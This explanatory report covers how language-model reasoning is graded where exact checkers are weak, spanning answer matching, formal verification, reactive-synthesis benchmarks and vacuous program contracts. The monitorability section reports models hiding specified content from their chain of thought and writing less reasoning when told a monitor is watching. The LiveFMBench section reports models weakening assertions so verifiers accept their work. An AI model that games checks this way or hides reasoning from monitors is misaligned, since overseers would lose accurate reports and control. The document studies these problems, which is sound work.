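# Evaluating language-model reasoning where no reliable automatic grader exists

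## What is an automatic grader, and when is it reliable?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Researchers evaluate one by giving it tasks and grading the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. A grader is any procedure that gives a piece of work a score or a pass/fail verdict, and it may be a program, a person or another model. An automatic grader, in the narrow sense, is a program that applies fixed rules, with no one using judgement during grading.

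Developers also use automatic graders to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the ones that pass the grader more likely. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, credit this method with substantial gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known one or run the code. They point out that creative writing and open-ended questions may have several good answers whose quality depends on context, and no fixed rule covers those.

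### Intent, specification and output

Grading involves an intent, a specification and an output. The intent is what the person who set the task wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. The specification sets out in writing, in ordinary language or a formal notation, what the output must satisfy. The output is what the model produced. A program can compare the output with a formal specification but not with the intent, which exists only in that person's head.

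Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". The paper's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another expects [1, 3, 4], which drops 2 entirely because it appeared twice. The request fits both readings, and only the user can say which is right.

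A grader can check the wrong thing even when the task sounds unambiguous. Suppose the specification is "return the list in ascending order", and the grader checks only that no element of the output is larger than the next. For the input [3, 1, 3], a program that returns an empty list passes, since an empty list has no elements in the wrong order. So does a program that returns [7, 8, 9]. Adding "with the same elements" to the specification excludes both, but the grader must also check that each element appears the same number of times, or [1, 3] would still pass. A check can also be too strict. If the grader requires every element to be strictly smaller than the next, it fails the correct answer, [1, 3, 3].

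Passing the empty list is a false acceptance, meaning the grader passes wrong work. Failing [1, 3, 3] is a false rejection, meaning the grader fails correct work. A specification is sound if it accepts no wrong behaviour and complete if it rejects no correct behaviour. (Lahiri swaps these two terms.) A formal specification that is both sound and complete is faithful to the intent.

Experts overlook such gaps too. Lahiri describes a formal specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it because it didn't require the shared elements to appear in the result. Automated testing found the gap, and replacing a one-way "if" with "if and only if" fixed it.

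### The kinds of grader

Answer matching is the simplest automatic method. The grader extracts the final answer from the model's output and compares it with a reference solution, which the benchmark's makers treat as correct. But the same answer can be written in many ways. *TinyV* (2025) catalogues cases in which a rule-based grader can reject a correct answer because of its notation, such as "f(x)=2x" where the reference has "f(x) = 2 x", or an interval that ends in ∞ where the reference has +∞.

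Errors of this sort are common enough to change scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on grader errors in reinforcement learning, reports that rule-based answer checkers in mathematics reach a precision of at least 0.99, meaning at most about 1% of the answers they accept are wrong. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accept, averages 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics but drops to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general-science questions. At those rates, a model that answered every science question correctly would score between 35% and 58%. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and these most often differed from the reference answer in language, format or notation.

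Graders also accept wrong answers, sometimes for reasons that are hard to guess from the task. The same audit found a grader that accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. The reference answer can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites a sample of tasks on translating questions into database queries, and 62% of the tasks had annotation errors. An evaluator can correct a score for the grader's error rates, but has to measure them first.

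The usual grader for programs is a test suite, a finite set of inputs with the expected behaviour for each. Running the sorting program on [3, 1, 3] and expecting [1, 3, 3] exposes the empty-list trick, even if nobody has noticed that the specification is missing a clause. But the result covers only that input, and a program that passes could still fail on negative numbers or on a list of a million elements.

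A formal verifier removes that limit. It tries to prove by logic that code meets a formal specification on every possible input. The developer writes the specification in a language designed for verification, such as Dafny. The proof covers more than any test suite could, but it shows only that the code meets the specification. If the sorting specification lacked its second clause, a verifier would correctly certify a program that always returns an empty list.

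Graders can use simulators to check designs for physical objects, such as circuits or mechanical parts. The simulator computes how the design would behave, and the grader compares the result with stated limits on quantities such as voltage or load. The verdict is only as reliable as the simulator's physical model. If that model leaves out heat, a design that would overheat can pass.

Where none of these fits, evaluators use substitutes. Human experts judge the work using their knowledge of the field. A rubric divides the judgement into separately scored criteria, usually weighted, which a person or a model applies. A model grader, often called an LLM (large language model) judge, is a language model that scores another model's output. Yang and colleagues accept that model judges make feedback possible on tasks without exact answers, but describe the scores as proxies for the real objective.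 They add that when a task is near or beyond expert difficulty, human evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors.

### A scale of what a pass can guarantee

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) places these methods on a scale called the Verification Autonomy Levels, loosely modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. A grader's level depends on where its grading standard comes from and what a pass guarantees.

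| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own declaration | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules derived from the text of the problem or the code, such as a required format | That the output matches the rules |
| L2 | An objective source independent of the model, such as a known answer, a measurement or the result of running code | That the proposed answer is correct |
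| L3 | A single property expressed in a system where a procedure can always decide it | That nothing is missing for that property, within a stated range of cases |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | That nothing is missing anywhere in that domain |
| L5 | A universal standard for any property | Impossible without restrictions |

The important step is from L2 to L3. Substituting x = 2 into the equation x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution, but it does not reveal that the model forgot −2. Checking more of the proposed answers will not help, because the missing answer is not among them. Yin calls this the "completeness blind spot" (completeness here means that no answer is missing, not that a specification is complete). A symbolic solver that derives every solution of the equation avoids this blind spot. Open-ended factual work such as medical diagnosis has no equivalent solver, and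 Yin argues that grading there cannot rise above L2.

Yin also requires the standard to be independent of the model under test. A second language model is external but may make the same kinds of mistake as the first, so Yin puts its verdict at L0. By the same reasoning, when a language model writes the statements and the proof checker Lean verifies the proofs, the proofs are at L4 but the statements are at L0. As in the sorting problem, a proof can be valid even if the statement it proves is not the one intended.

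The scale helps identify where a standard came from, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. Answer matching is rated L2 whether it accepts nine in ten correct answers or only four, and a model grader that nearly always agrees with experts is rated L0, the same as one that guesses. The L2 guarantee also assumes that the reference is correct, and the database example shows that references can be wrong. Yin, the sole author, presents the work as conceptual. It rests on a survey of 17 papers, 11 of them assessed from their abstracts. In two of the four case studies, adding verification did not improve accuracy.

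### What graders can see of a model's reasoning

"Reasoning" may refer to a model's final answer, its written argument, or the steps it actually took, which are computations inside the model. The written argument includes any proof or explanation meant for the reader, as well as the chain of thought, which is the working that many models write out before they answer. The chain of thought may only partly reflect the computations inside the model.

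Answer matching checks only the final answer, so a correct answer with a faulty proof passes. Test suites and simulators check how a finished program or design behaves. A formal verifier can check each step of a written formal proof, while human experts and model graders can read arguments in ordinary language. None of these methods shows the steps inside the model.

Even so, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to think that the chain of thought carries information about those steps. On some tasks, a model cannot succeed without writing out its reasoning, so the text is part of how it does the task. On others, the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning but tends to anyway, which is helpful but less dependable.

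Language models need written working for fewer tasks than they used to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

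An earlier study in 2026 suggested slower progress. Gould, Ward and colleagues tested models without a chain of thought on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. Redwood Research's summary of that work, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put the models' ability at about three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning and projected that it could reach 25 minutes by 2030. The two studies used different problems, so the difference between 3 and 40 minutes is not a growth rate, but the projection now looks cautious, at least for mathematics.

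Ordinary progress appears to be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written working as they get better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains. AISI tested this control by telling models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI has separately found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

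A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, so a grader can assess the proof as a piece of writing. But problems arise when an evaluator treats the written argument as a record of how the model works, or treats a missing argument as a sign that no reasoning took place.

### Construct validity

A benchmark supports the general claim that a model "can reason" only if its tasks represent reasoning well. Whether a test measures what its makers say it measures is called construct validity. Psychologists developed the idea for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is separate from the accuracy of the grader, since a grader could mark every answer correctly on a test that has little to do with the ability it is supposed to measure.

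For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that nearly every benchmark paper had a weakness in how it defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers or supported its claims. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

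The review also found that the field relies heavily on the simplest grader, exact matching, which was used in 81.3% of the benchmarks, compared with 17.1% for model graders and 13.0% for human ratings. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures exclude benchmarks that companies released without peer review. On 46 papers that two reviewers coded, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

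Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems scored by exact match. They judge it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, though models have probably seen some of the questions or close relatives in training, since scores drop on newly written problems of the same kind. They are more doubtful that a GSM8K score is evidence of general logical reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a single score does not distinguish misreading from bad reasoning.

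## What does a benchmark with an exact checker measure, and where does the checking stop?

GSM8K can use exact matching because each problem has a single number as its answer. Reactive synthesis, a problem Alonzo Church posed in 1957, has a stronger exact grader, a formal verifier, which needs no list of correct answers. The solver has to construct a system, usually a hardware circuit, that meets a logical specification of how it must respond to an endless stream of inputs. A specification is realizable if some circuit can meet it whatever inputs arrive. If no circuit can, the solver has to show that.

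*Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) tests large reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, on this problem. It starts with formal specifications, where the checking is exact, and then moves to circuits of arbitrary size and requests in ordinary language, where it isn't exact.

### The completion detector

One example is a completion detector for 27 clients, which might be processors working on parts of a job. In each clock cycle, any client can signal that it has finished. The detector's single output, allFinished, may come on only when every client has signalled since the output was last on. If every client signals, the output must eventually come on.

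The formal specification uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. "G p" means that p holds now and in every later cycle, and "X p" means that p holds in the next cycle. "p W q", read as "p weak until q", means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does. With ¬ for "not" and → for "implies", the detector has three rules:

- ¬allFinished W finished[i], for every client i. From the start, the output stays off until client i has signalled.
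- G (allFinished → X (¬allFinished W finished[i])), for every client i. Each time the output has been on, it stays off from the next cycle until client i signals again.
- G ((G ¬allFinished) → (G ¬finished[i] for at least one client i)). If the output never comes on again, at least one client never signals again.

The circuit in the paper keeps one bit of memory per client. In each cycle it sets the bits of the clients that are signalling, and once all the bits are set, it turns the output on and clears the memory. With three clients that signal in cycles 1, 2 and 3, the output comes on in cycle 3 and goes off in cycle 4. The rules set no deadline, so a circuit that waited a thousand cycles before reporting could satisfy them too.

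### Proposal, check, counterexample, repair

The language model reads the specification and proposes a circuit in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Software then translates the circuit into a form that can be analysed by a model checker, which verifies systems with a finite number of states. The checker either proves that every possible execution satisfies the specification or returns a counterexample, an execution that violates it. If it returns a counterexample, the researchers pass it back to the language model, ask it to repair the design, and check the new version.

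Suppose the model's circuit doesn't clear the detector's memory. The output comes on correctly in cycle 3 but is still on in cycle 4, although no client has signalled again. The model checker would return those four cycles as a counterexample to the second rule. Schmitt and colleagues also split each specification so that the checker tests one guarantee at a time, which identifies the rule the circuit broke.

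For an unrealizable specification, the model has to propose an environment strategy, a circuit that picks the inputs so that no system can satisfy the specification. For example, no circuit can always make its output match the *next* input, because the environment can wait for the output and then send the opposite. The model checker verifies this strategy too, so a model gets no credit just for guessing that a specification is unrealizable.

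### Why checking is easier than solving

*Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (Fearnley, Peled and Schewe, 2012) starts from the classic result that LTL synthesis is 2-EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time needed grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the specification. Model checking is PSPACE-complete, which means that the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of its input, and the time at most exponentially. Ignoring constants, when n is 10, a single exponential gives 1,024 steps, while a double exponential gives a number of steps with 309 digits.

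The two exponentials come from two steps in the standard method, which *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) describes. The solver first translates the formula into an automaton, an abstract machine that recognises the executions the formula allows. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. The solver then makes it deterministic, so that each input and output lead to exactly one next state, which can cause a second exponential increase. Finally, the solver treats the automaton as a game in which one player picks the inputs and the other picks the outputs. A winning strategy for the output player is a circuit that meets the specification.

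The proposed circuit already fixes every response, so a model checker doesn't have to find a strategy. *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) cites an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the size of the formula but linear in the number of states in the system. A circuit with k bits of memory can have 2ᵏ states, and the 27-client detector has about 134 million. Modern model checkers avoid visiting states one by one, but a large circuit can still exceed the ten-minute limit used in these experiments.

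An exact checker lets a benchmark include tasks that are much harder to solve than to grade. In a circuit-design task, the grader accepts any circuit that works, including designs the benchmark's makers never thought of. The makers don't need to know whether a task has a solution.

### Results on the competition specifications

Schmitt and colleagues took all 1,586 specifications from the LTL track of SYNTCOMP 2025, the field's annual competition, and removed names and comments that might give hints. They ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026) at their highest reasoning settings. For comparison, they used the competition results of the two best dedicated tools, ltlsynt and SemML.

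| Solver | No counterexamples | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML | 1,295 | – | – |
| ltlsynt | 1,297 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

GPT-5.5 solved 88% of the specifications at its first attempt and 92% after two rounds of counterexamples, while ltlsynt solved 82%. Gemini improved by more percentage points with feedback, but it also had more failures to fix. Each model fixed about two in five of the specifications it had failed at first. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts alone, since the experiment didn't test how the models did when they retried without seeing a counterexample.

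Many of these tasks had no recorded answer, so an answer-matching grader could not have scored them. The competition's data lists 458 specifications as realizable and 419 as unrealizable, and leaves the other 709 open. GPT-5.5's first attempts included 640 verified circuits and 752 verified environment strategies, so at least 515 of them settled open specifications. By the same arithmetic, ltlsynt settled at least 420.

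The amount of reasoning mattered far more than the feedback. With no reasoning tokens, GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications. It solved 911 at the low setting, which averaged about 1,000 reasoning tokens per task, and 1,392 at the highest setting, which averaged about 6,900. A score of 1,467 therefore measures the model with a particular reasoning budget and help from a model checker. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) had reported the opposite ranking with GPT-5. That model solved 229 of 433 realizable specifications in one attempt at a medium setting, while ltlsynt produced circuits for 396.

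The mix of tasks also affects the comparison. Some of the 1,586 specifications are the same problem at different sizes, and the completion detector alone appears at ten. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* that the organisers generate larger versions of a specification when the existing ones are too easy for more than one tool. Larger versions are hard for tools that build automata, but the Verilog for the detector is barely longer with 27 clients than with three. When Schmitt and colleagues tested only the largest version from each of 57 families of specifications, the dedicated tools solved 19, while Gemini averaged 38.3 and GPT-5.5 averaged 41.0. So much of the models' overall lead may come from large circuits with a simple repeating pattern.

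Even in this setting, the grader can't always determine whether a circuit is correct. Schmitt and colleagues count a circuit as unsolved if the model checker runs out of time, so their scores are lower bounds. They report that this happened in a significant fraction of cases. Under the competition's rules for 2018 to 2021, the organisers instead assumed a tool's circuit was correct if it was too large to check, although this came up only a handful of times.

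### Correct circuits that nobody wants

The completion detector's specification has a gap, much like the sorting specification that accepted an empty list. The first printed rule is in a section headed INITIALLY. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (Jacobs, Pérez and Schlehuber-Caissier, 2023) defines that section as an assumption, so the other rules apply only in executions where that rule holds. But the rule is about the circuit's own output, so a circuit can break it by turning allFinished on in the first cycle, before every client has signalled, and can then leave the output on forever. Neither paper points this out, but it follows from the definitions, and a model checker would be right to accept such a circuit. Moving the rule to PRESET, the section for requirements on the circuit's initial behaviour, would close the gap. The circuit printed in the paper doesn't exploit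 it.

A typical specification has the form "if the environment keeps these assumptions, the system keeps these guarantees". Researchers have known for years that a system can satisfy such a specification by making the assumptions fail. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win as long as no player gets injured, and then injures one. Its technical example is a circuit that must grant every request in the next cycle. The circuit may assume that the environment never stops making requests and never repeats one before getting a grant. A circuit that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the environment must either repeat it too early or stop making requests, and both break an assumption.

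One remedy is to allow only assumptions that the environment can keep whatever the system does. A tool can test for this by swapping the roles of the system and the environment. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong, so it would also rule out some useful specifications. *Natural Synthesis* does not report how many accepted circuits succeeded by making the environment break an assumption. A similar problem arises in program verification when a program's contract omits something the programmer wanted.

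### Circuits of any size

Engineers often want one design that works for any number of clients. In Verilog, they can write a template with a parameter n and set its value later. Schmitt and colleagues asked the models to write such templates for the 57 families. Checking a template for every n is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can give a correct answer for every template and specification. They therefore checked each template at particular sizes, up to the largest in the competition.

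On average over three runs, Gemini solved 35.0 of the 57, or 38.3 with counterexamples, and GPT-5.5 solved 35.7 with or without them. These numbers are close to the models' results at a single fixed size, but they rest on weaker evidence. A failure at one size still proves that a template is wrong, but a template that passes at every tested size may fail at a larger one. For example, a detector that counts finished clients in a five-bit counter, which can hold numbers only up to 31, would pass at every size up to 27 but would never report completion with 32 clients.

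Undecidability rules out a general grader, but someone can still prove that a particular template is correct. The short argument for the detector is that, for any n, each memory bit records whether its client has signalled since the output was last on. The experiment asked only for templates, but a benchmark could also require the model to supply such a proof, which a proof checker could verify.

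### Starting from ordinary language

In the last experiment, Schmitt and colleagues described each of the 57 families in ordinary language, again at the largest size. Gemini 3.1 Pro designed circuits from these descriptions in two ways. In one, it first translated the description into a formal specification, a step called autoformalization, and then designed the circuit from that. In the other, it designed the circuit directly from the description. The researchers checked the circuits against the original, hand-written formal specifications. On average, 30.0 of the 57 circuits met them with autoformalization and 31.7 without it.

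These verdicts are proofs, but they require the hand-written specification. To test whether the model's own formalizations could replace it, the researchers used a tool that looks for an execution that one specification allows and the other forbids. If the tool proves that none exists, the two specifications are equivalent.

| Model's formalization compared with the hand-written one | Average number out of 57 |
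|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 9.3 |
| Proved different | 8.7 |
| Invalid syntax after three attempts | 12.7 |
| No result within 30 minutes | 26.3 |

The check could determine whether the meanings matched for only 18 of the 57, and those split almost evenly between equivalent and different. Comparing two LTL formulas is PSPACE-complete, like model checking, and the researchers had chosen the largest sizes. The formalizations proved different aren't all mistakes, since a description can be ambiguous and the model may have picked another reasonable reading. The model sometimes designed a correct circuit even when its formalization had invalid syntax that no tool could read, apparently because it had kept the meaning and could ignore the errors.

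The circuits give another way to judge the formalizations. By the first route, 33.7 circuits met the model's own formalization, but only 25.7 of those also met the hand-written one. Without the hand-written specifications, an evaluator would have reported 33.7 successes, with no proof that about a quarter of them did what the description's author wanted. Some of these may be correct circuits for which the check timed out. About four other circuits met the hand-written specification but did not pass against the model's own.

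In the experiment, the formal specifications came first and the researchers wrote the descriptions to match them, so each description had a precise meaning to recover. A hardware designer usually starts with a rough idea and has no formula to compare against. If an evaluator then checks a model's circuit against the same model's formalization, the two could agree because both rest on the same misreading of the request.

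## When a verifier accepts a program, does the program do what was wanted?

Program verification has the same weakness as the circuit experiment, because a proof is useful only if the specification matches what was intended. Language models increasingly write the specification as well as the program.

The specification for a single function is usually a contract. The precondition states which inputs the function has to handle, and the postcondition states what must be true of its output. A function that finds the largest number in a list might have the precondition that the list isn't empty and the postcondition that the result is in the list and no element is larger.

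A Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, consists of a precondition P, a program C and a postcondition Q. It holds if the output of C satisfies Q whenever the input satisfies P and C finishes. When a verifier accepts a program, it has proved this triple.

A triple can hold even when it tells us nothing about the program. If the precondition P is never true, as with "n is below 0 and above 10", no input satisfies it, so there is no case in which C could fail. If the postcondition Q is always true, no output can violate it. Either way, any program passes. Leaving out the postcondition has the same effect as writing one that is always true.

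### Empty contracts

Some systems often produce empty contracts. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 contracts for Java methods. Six language models and two older tools had written the contracts, and the verifier OpenJML had accepted them all. Of these contracts, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in more than half of those cases the output was the original method with nothing added. One combination of model and prompt got 255 methods accepted in this way, none with a contract.

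Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest acceptance rate. OpenJML accepted its contracts for 94.2% of the methods in one benchmark and 66.9% in another, while the best results with language models were 68.3% and 37.6%. Houdini starts with many candidate clauses built from templates and deletes the ones that the verifier refutes. But the verifier never refutes preconditions, because it treats them as assumptions, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input.

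Misu and colleagues also measured how much of a method's behaviour each contract captured. They took correct input-output pairs and altered the outputs slightly, for example by adding 1. A good postcondition accepts the correct pairs and rejects the altered ones. Only 35.6% of the accepted contracts did both at least three quarters of the time. Houdini met this threshold for 2% of the methods in the first benchmark and almost none in the second. The measure is rough, since it matched two human raters on only 67 of 100 contracts, but that error is far too small to explain Houdini's low scores.

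A contract can also specify some of a method's behaviour but leave out most of it. One of the Java methods swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. OpenJML accepted a contract that a model wrote for this method. The contract's precondition is that the character lies between "A" and "z" in the computer's character order, which excludes "+", although the method handles it correctly. The postcondition is that a lower-case letter gives some upper-case letter, so it would let "b" become "Q", and it doesn't restrict the result for upper-case letters.

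In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case. They reran a published method for generating Dafny programs, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The example in the method's prompt had none either. It listed the expected results in test statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. So for most of these programs, Dafny had proved basic properties, such as that the program would finish, but not that its answers were right.

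Even so, 92.6% of all the programs passed HumanEval's tests. A program with an empty contract can still be correct, but its proof is no evidence that it is.

Fully verified programs can also fail tests. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that rejects a postcondition unless it refers to a definition in a separate specification. On two benchmarks in the programming language Rust, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of the specifications may have been wrong, but the failures could also come from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests. The rule is a rough filter because it rejects a meaningful postcondition such as "the result is 2x" if the model writes it out directly, and accepts one that refers to a definition that is always true.

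### Changing what the verifier has to prove

A model can also get a proof accepted by altering the task. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 630 C programs, each with at least one assertion, a statement that must be true when the program reaches that line. The models had to add the annotations a verifier needs to prove the assertions. Because they returned the whole program, they could also change other parts of it.

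In one case, the assertion was that every element of an array is zero. The model replaced it with a weaker assertion that allowed the value 1 at very large positions. The arrays in this program have fewer than 100,000 elements, so the exception never applies, but working that out was part of the task. The verifier accepted the weaker assertion, but the original remained unproved.

To catch such changes, Xu and colleagues compared the structure of each returned program with the original and checked that every original assertion was still there. Each of the 15 models they tested altered the original structure or assertions at least once. When they excluded the altered programs, measured success fell by about a fifth. For example, among models that answered without extended reasoning, the average success rate on the older programs fell from 23.7% to 17.9% with one attempt per program.

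Xu and colleagues call some of this behaviour cheating, but not every change helped the model pass. One model turned a variable into a constant, which did not affect the result and may just be a coding habit. An evaluator can prevent both kinds of change by copying only the model's annotations into the original program.

### Comparing a contract with a reference

Many faulty contracts aren't empty, and the program is unchanged. If the benchmark has a reference contract, an evaluator can look for faults by comparing the two. Call the generated precondition and postcondition P and Q, and those of the reference P₀ and Q₀. The generated contract is sound, relative to the reference, if two implications hold:

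- P₀ → P. It covers every input that the reference covers.
- Q → Q₀. It permits only outputs that the reference permits.

It is complete if the opposite implications hold:

- P → P₀. It covers no input that the reference leaves out.
- Q₀ → Q. It permits every output that the reference permits.

If all four hold, the contracts are equivalent. A precondition that is too narrow makes a contract unsound, because the contract guarantees nothing about inputs outside its precondition and a program can do anything on them. This explains the directions for the preconditions, which may look backwards.

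*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated contract required the result to be as short as the shortest list in the collection, but it didn't require the result to be in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the contract permits the correct answer, [3], and also [9], which has length 1 but isn't in the collection. The implication Q → Q₀ therefore fails, so the contract is unsound. It is still complete, because it permits every output that the reference permits. The verifier accepted the program because it returned a list of the right length.

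### How many accepted contracts match the reference

Wang and colleagues used Verus, a verifier for Rust, on 762 tasks that each came with a program and a reference contract. Four systems, using five language models between them, produced 13,716 files, each containing a program, a generated contract and a proof. Verus accepted about half, and 7,081 of the accepted files were suitable for further checks.

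The researchers ran three checks on each contract. They asked Verus to prove that the precondition was never true or the postcondition always true. They tested the contract on correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs. They also asked Verus to prove the four implications. Only 42.3% of the accepted contracts passed all three checks, while 53.5% had at least one flag and the rest had a check that didn't finish. Only 104 contracts were completely empty, so the systems in this study had a different problem from Houdini's.

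The tests alone rejected 23.6% of the accepted contracts. Of the contracts that passed every available test, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

The other 36.8% are not all wrong, because a proof can fail for other reasons. The automatic solver behind Verus can fail to prove a true statement. The researchers' method can also fail on contracts that agree on every permitted input, because it compares postconditions on all inputs, including those that the preconditions exclude. Suppose that both contracts require n to be positive, but one requires the result to be n and the other requires it to be the absolute value of n. These results are the same for every permitted input but differ for n = −2, so the comparison fails. Wang and colleagues accepted this imprecision because comparing the clauses separately shows which one might need attention.

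About 24% of all accepted contracts were flagged because of a specific counterexample or a proof that the contract was empty, and another 29% were flagged only because a proof failed. The share of contracts that really differ from their references could therefore be anywhere from about 24% to 53%, or slightly outside that range, since some checks never finished.

Acceptance is some evidence that a contract matches its reference. Verus proved 46.8% of the accepted contracts equivalent to their references, compared with 14.5% of those that failed only at the proof stage. But acceptance rates are a poor way to rank models. In one comparison, Verus accepted contracts from DeepSeek-Reasoner on 24 percentage points more tasks than contracts from Llama, yet the two models did not clearly differ in how many of their contracts matched the reference.

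The tests also missed some faulty contracts. To measure how many, the researchers altered contracts equivalent to the reference, making 943 versions that each had a known difference. The tests caught 81.8% of them, but none of the 72 whose postcondition was too strict. The correct outputs in the tests came from running a program that also met the stricter postcondition. Suppose the task is to find any position of a number in a list, and the program returns the first. A contract that demands the first position would pass every such test, even though it would reject a correct program that returns the last.

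### Testing a specification without a reference

Reference contracts take a lot of work to write. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) avoided them by using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site with a large store of test cases. A model received each problem in ordinary language and had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, but not the program itself.

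The researchers sorted the test cases into four groups. They illustrate the groups with a simpler problem, finding the first position (counting from 0) of a number k in a sorted list, or returning −1 if k isn't there.

| Group | Test case | What the specification should do | A fault the test exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Accept | It requires every number to be larger than the one before |
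| Invalid inputs | [3, 2, 3] | Reject | It checks the list's length but not its order |
| Correct outputs | −1, for k = 24 in the first list | Accept | It doesn't allow −1 |
| Wrong outputs | 3, for k = 20 in the first list | Reject | It allows any position of k, not just the first |

These tests can't always be run directly on a Verus specification, because it can contain conditions such as "for every position i", which a verifier can reason about but a computer can't normally execute. Agarwal and colleagues extended a feature of Verus that converts many such specifications into ordinary Rust code. For each test, the grader first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the case. If it can't prove either, it runs the converted code.

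Many of the tests came from "hacks" on Codeforces, so they reflect mistakes that people actually made. After a competitor's program has passed the official tests, another competitor can propose an input designed to break it. If the site rules that the input is invalid, the researchers test whether the specification rejects it too. If the input is valid, they use the program's output as an example of a correct or wrong answer, depending on the site's verdict.

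The hacks supplied most of the cases that a specification should reject. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs for 76.6% of the problems. When the specifications also had to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs, its score fell to 57.8%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 77.8%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, though many of their specifications failed because they didn't compile. A specification that passes could still be wrong on a case that no competitor tried.

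Models often failed to specify problems they could solve. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had only one correct output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The same model wrote Python programs that passed the tests for 153 of them.

The researchers also had GPT-5.3-Codex grade its own specifications. It passed 49 of the 191 (26%) that the tests had shown to be faulty. A different model might do better or worse, particularly as this one was judging its own work.

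### Errors in the references

When a generated contract doesn't match the reference, the reference may be at fault. Wang and colleagues searched their 762 reference contracts for signs of this, such as several models independently writing the same stronger contract, and selected 61 for review. Two reviewers and an expert compared each one with its program and identified 36 candidate defects. Twenty of these contracts were missing a guarantee, seven contained an incorrect condition, six were empty, and three involved a property that a Verus contract can't express.

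The researchers chose the 61 references because they looked suspicious, and nobody reviewed the other 701, so the 59% figure doesn't estimate how many references are wrong across the whole benchmark. The defects are only candidates because the review compared the contracts with the programs, not with what the tasks asked for.

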